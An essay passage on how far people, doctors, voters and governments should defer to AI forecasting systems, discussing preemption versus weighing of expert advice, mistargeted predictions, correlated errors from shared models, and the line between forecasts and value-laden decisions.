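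The main argument for preemption is that if I am worse at the subject than the authority, and follow it except when my own reasons seem strong enough, my exceptions will usually be mistakes. The authority may also have already considered my reasons, in which case adding them again counts them twice. Zagzebski had people in mind, and an oracle may not have beliefs in her sense, but the argument applies to any reliable source.

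The rival view is that an authority's opinion is one more piece of evidence, even if a very strong one. Someone who weighs all their evidence correctly can't expect to do worse than someone who always defers, because they can still give the authority's opinion all the weight when that is correct. Jennifer Lackey also objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. Zagzebski can reply that they may still withdraw their trust, but it is hard to see what could justify that except the reasons they were supposed to set aside.

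The disagreement is partly about how an ideal reasoner would use advice and partly about how real people use it. In theory, someone who gives advice the correct weight is never worse off for having it, but the experiments suggest that people weight advice badly. A doctor, a voter and a minister would each face this problem in a different form.

A doctor has a hunch that the oracle's diagnosis is wrong. On the preemption view, she should ask whether the oracle is more reliable than she is for this type of case and, if it is, set the hunch aside. On the weighing view, the hunch still counts a little, perhaps enough to justify a cheap test but not a change of treatment. Both views let her take into account something she noticed that wasn't in the notes, such as a patient who seemed to be hiding how much he drinks. Telling the oracle what she saw and asking again is often better than overriding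 it.

Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong AI recommendation and for rejecting a right one. England's National Health Service has received its first negligence claims in which AI may have played a part.

A voter who accepts preemption would adopt the oracle's forecast of how each party's policies would affect wages, even if it contradicts his long-held beliefs. A voter who weighs evidence would move his own forecast most of the way towards the oracle's. Neither view requires him to adopt the oracle's opinion about how much wages matter compared with clean air, unless he thinks there are truths about such things and the oracle is better at finding them.

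Under preemption, **a minister** should not let her own impression of whether a policy will work affect the forecast she uses. On the weighing view, she might keep some weight on what she knows about the officials who will carry it out. But she also has to explain her decision to a parliament and to the people it will leave worse off. The oracle's record of usually being right may be a good reason for her to believe it, but it gives them very little to examine or dispute. She therefore has a reason to demand an explanation that the doctor, alone with a well-tested system, may not need.

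### Why organisations leave good forecasts unused

Accurate forecasts have existed for years, but most organisations make little use of them. De Neufville blames the form they come in. An official given a 30% chance of a coup also needs to know why a coup might happen, what would make it less likely, and how the alternatives compare before she can decide what to do. Assembling a panel of human forecasters to answer these questions is usually too slow and expensive. He thinks AI could make such forecasts useful to everyone, because it can keep answering questions.

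Alexander, writing in July 2026, agrees that the price will change who asks for forecasts. He paid $8 and waited five minutes for an AI forecast of whether a new project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. The forecast was 7%, compared with 8.8% from a competing AI and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. He expects businesses to start asking how much money a new product will make, and political consultants to ask whether an advertisement will help their candidate. He also thinks people will find an exact probability more believable from a machine than from a person.

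He is much less hopeful about public policy. Governments already keep policies that hardly any expert supports, so one more expert opposing them may change nothing. Many people with an AI on their phones still repeat claims it could quickly correct. In the long run, a series of impressive successes might make the public more willing to rely on AI judgement.

His own behaviour supports the gloomier view. He asked about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause to which his movement has committed much of its money and effort. The two systems' forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they are good at and kept his hopes, which he admits is "a bad look". His reason was that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, but he applied it after seeing an answer he disliked. A fairer practice is to decide in advance which kinds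 of question an oracle can be trusted on, and then to ask whether one would have doubted a forecast of 60% as much.

### Who chooses the question, and who gets to ask

A forecast can be accurate and still serve the wrong aim. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell, possibly because a shop that bakes exactly what it expects to sell will often run out. Someone still has to decide how much waste to accept in order to disappoint fewer customers.

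An American health algorithm shows how serious the choice of what to predict can be. Its operators wanted to offer the sickest patients extra care, but the system predicted how much each patient would cost. Sánchez recounts an audit of 49,618 patients, which found that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm ranked them as healthier. In a simulation that measured illness directly, the share of Black patients among those selected for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The system predicted costs well, but the people who used it couldn't see that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

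*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that this limit applies to forecasting in general, which is good for evaluating possibilities but does not determine which ones deserve attention. An oracle could also suggest questions, but whoever chooses which ones to pursue would keep much of the power.

Unequal access to good forecasts matters most where people compete. A forecast of the price of wheat, for example, is worth most to a trader if no one else has it. Alexander expects finance to change first, and advises ordinary people to stay out of prediction markets once machines dominate them. But he also expects the large AI companies to copy what the specialised forecasting firms have built, which would give anyone with a chatbot good forecasts.

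People can also have access to an oracle's answers without evidence that they work. Hospitals in Latin America usually import AI tools without testing them locally, and when Sánchez searched for trials from the region that compared doctors with and without AI, he found none that met his criteria.

### One adviser for everyone

Suppose 100 hospitals face the same question, and each consults a different adviser with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about five hospitals will get a wrong answer, and the chance that 20 or more do is below one in a million. If all 100 consult the same oracle with the same error rate, the expected number of wrong answers is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 hospitals get a wrong answer.

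Whether this is worse depends on how much harm the mistakes do when they happen at the same time. If a hundred banks sell the same asset on the same day, they can cause a crash that none would have caused alone, whereas a hundred bad restaurant orders do no more harm together than they would separately.

Sharing an adviser also removes a way to catch its mistakes. If three independent advisers are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Three people who consult the same oracle get none of this benefit by comparing answers. The close agreement between the two AI systems that Alexander tried is reassuring only if they have different models, sources and habits of reasoning, but forecasting companies mostly build on the same few models.

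A shared adviser can fail for a long time before anyone notices. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor saw one alert at a time and couldn't work out the error rate, so finding the problem took outsiders with records of thousands of patients. A shared oracle would need the same kind of outside audit, done regularly.

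When a group relies on one model, its members' errors don't always become more alike. Schoenegger and colleagues expected their chatbots to make people's forecasts more similar and so make the group's average less accurate, but their data didn't consistently show this. Participants could consult the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Alexander proposes prediction markets in which hundreds of different AI agents bet against each other, so that nobody has to depend on a single company's system. This would correct errors unique to one agent, but not errors they all share because of similar training.

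### Facts, values and the right to decide

The override rule applies only when there is a mistake to catch. Suppose an oracle correctly tells a patient that surgery offers her the longest life, and she refuses because she would rather spend her last year at home. She has used the forecast to choose what she wants, and has not made an error that a better adviser would have prevented.

Alexander suggests that AI systems should answer such questions with forecasts rather than recommendations. Asked how to vote, a system would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss which the user prefers. Asked whether to marry someone, it might estimate an 85% chance of divorce within five years. Leaving the value judgement to the user is sensible, but the choice of what to describe can still favour some values over others, for example if a description of a future government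 covers incomes in detail and leaves out prisons.

Other decisions depend on who makes them. An oracle might forecast with 99.9% confidence that a candidate will win an election, but the candidate doesn't take office until people have voted. Even an accurate forecast that a patient would agree to an operation isn't consent. Courts, parliaments and elections are meant to produce good decisions, but they also give the people affected a say and someone to hold responsible. So a government that replaced them with an oracle could wrong its citizens even if it made fewer mistakes.

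Most public decisions involve questions of fact, value and legitimacy. An official who announces that the oracle recommends raising the levee can use the accuracy of its river forecast to hide that the decision also involves a choice between homes and farms, and that nobody asked the farmers. The city could instead publish the forecasts for each option, state how it values homes and farms, and let the council vote.
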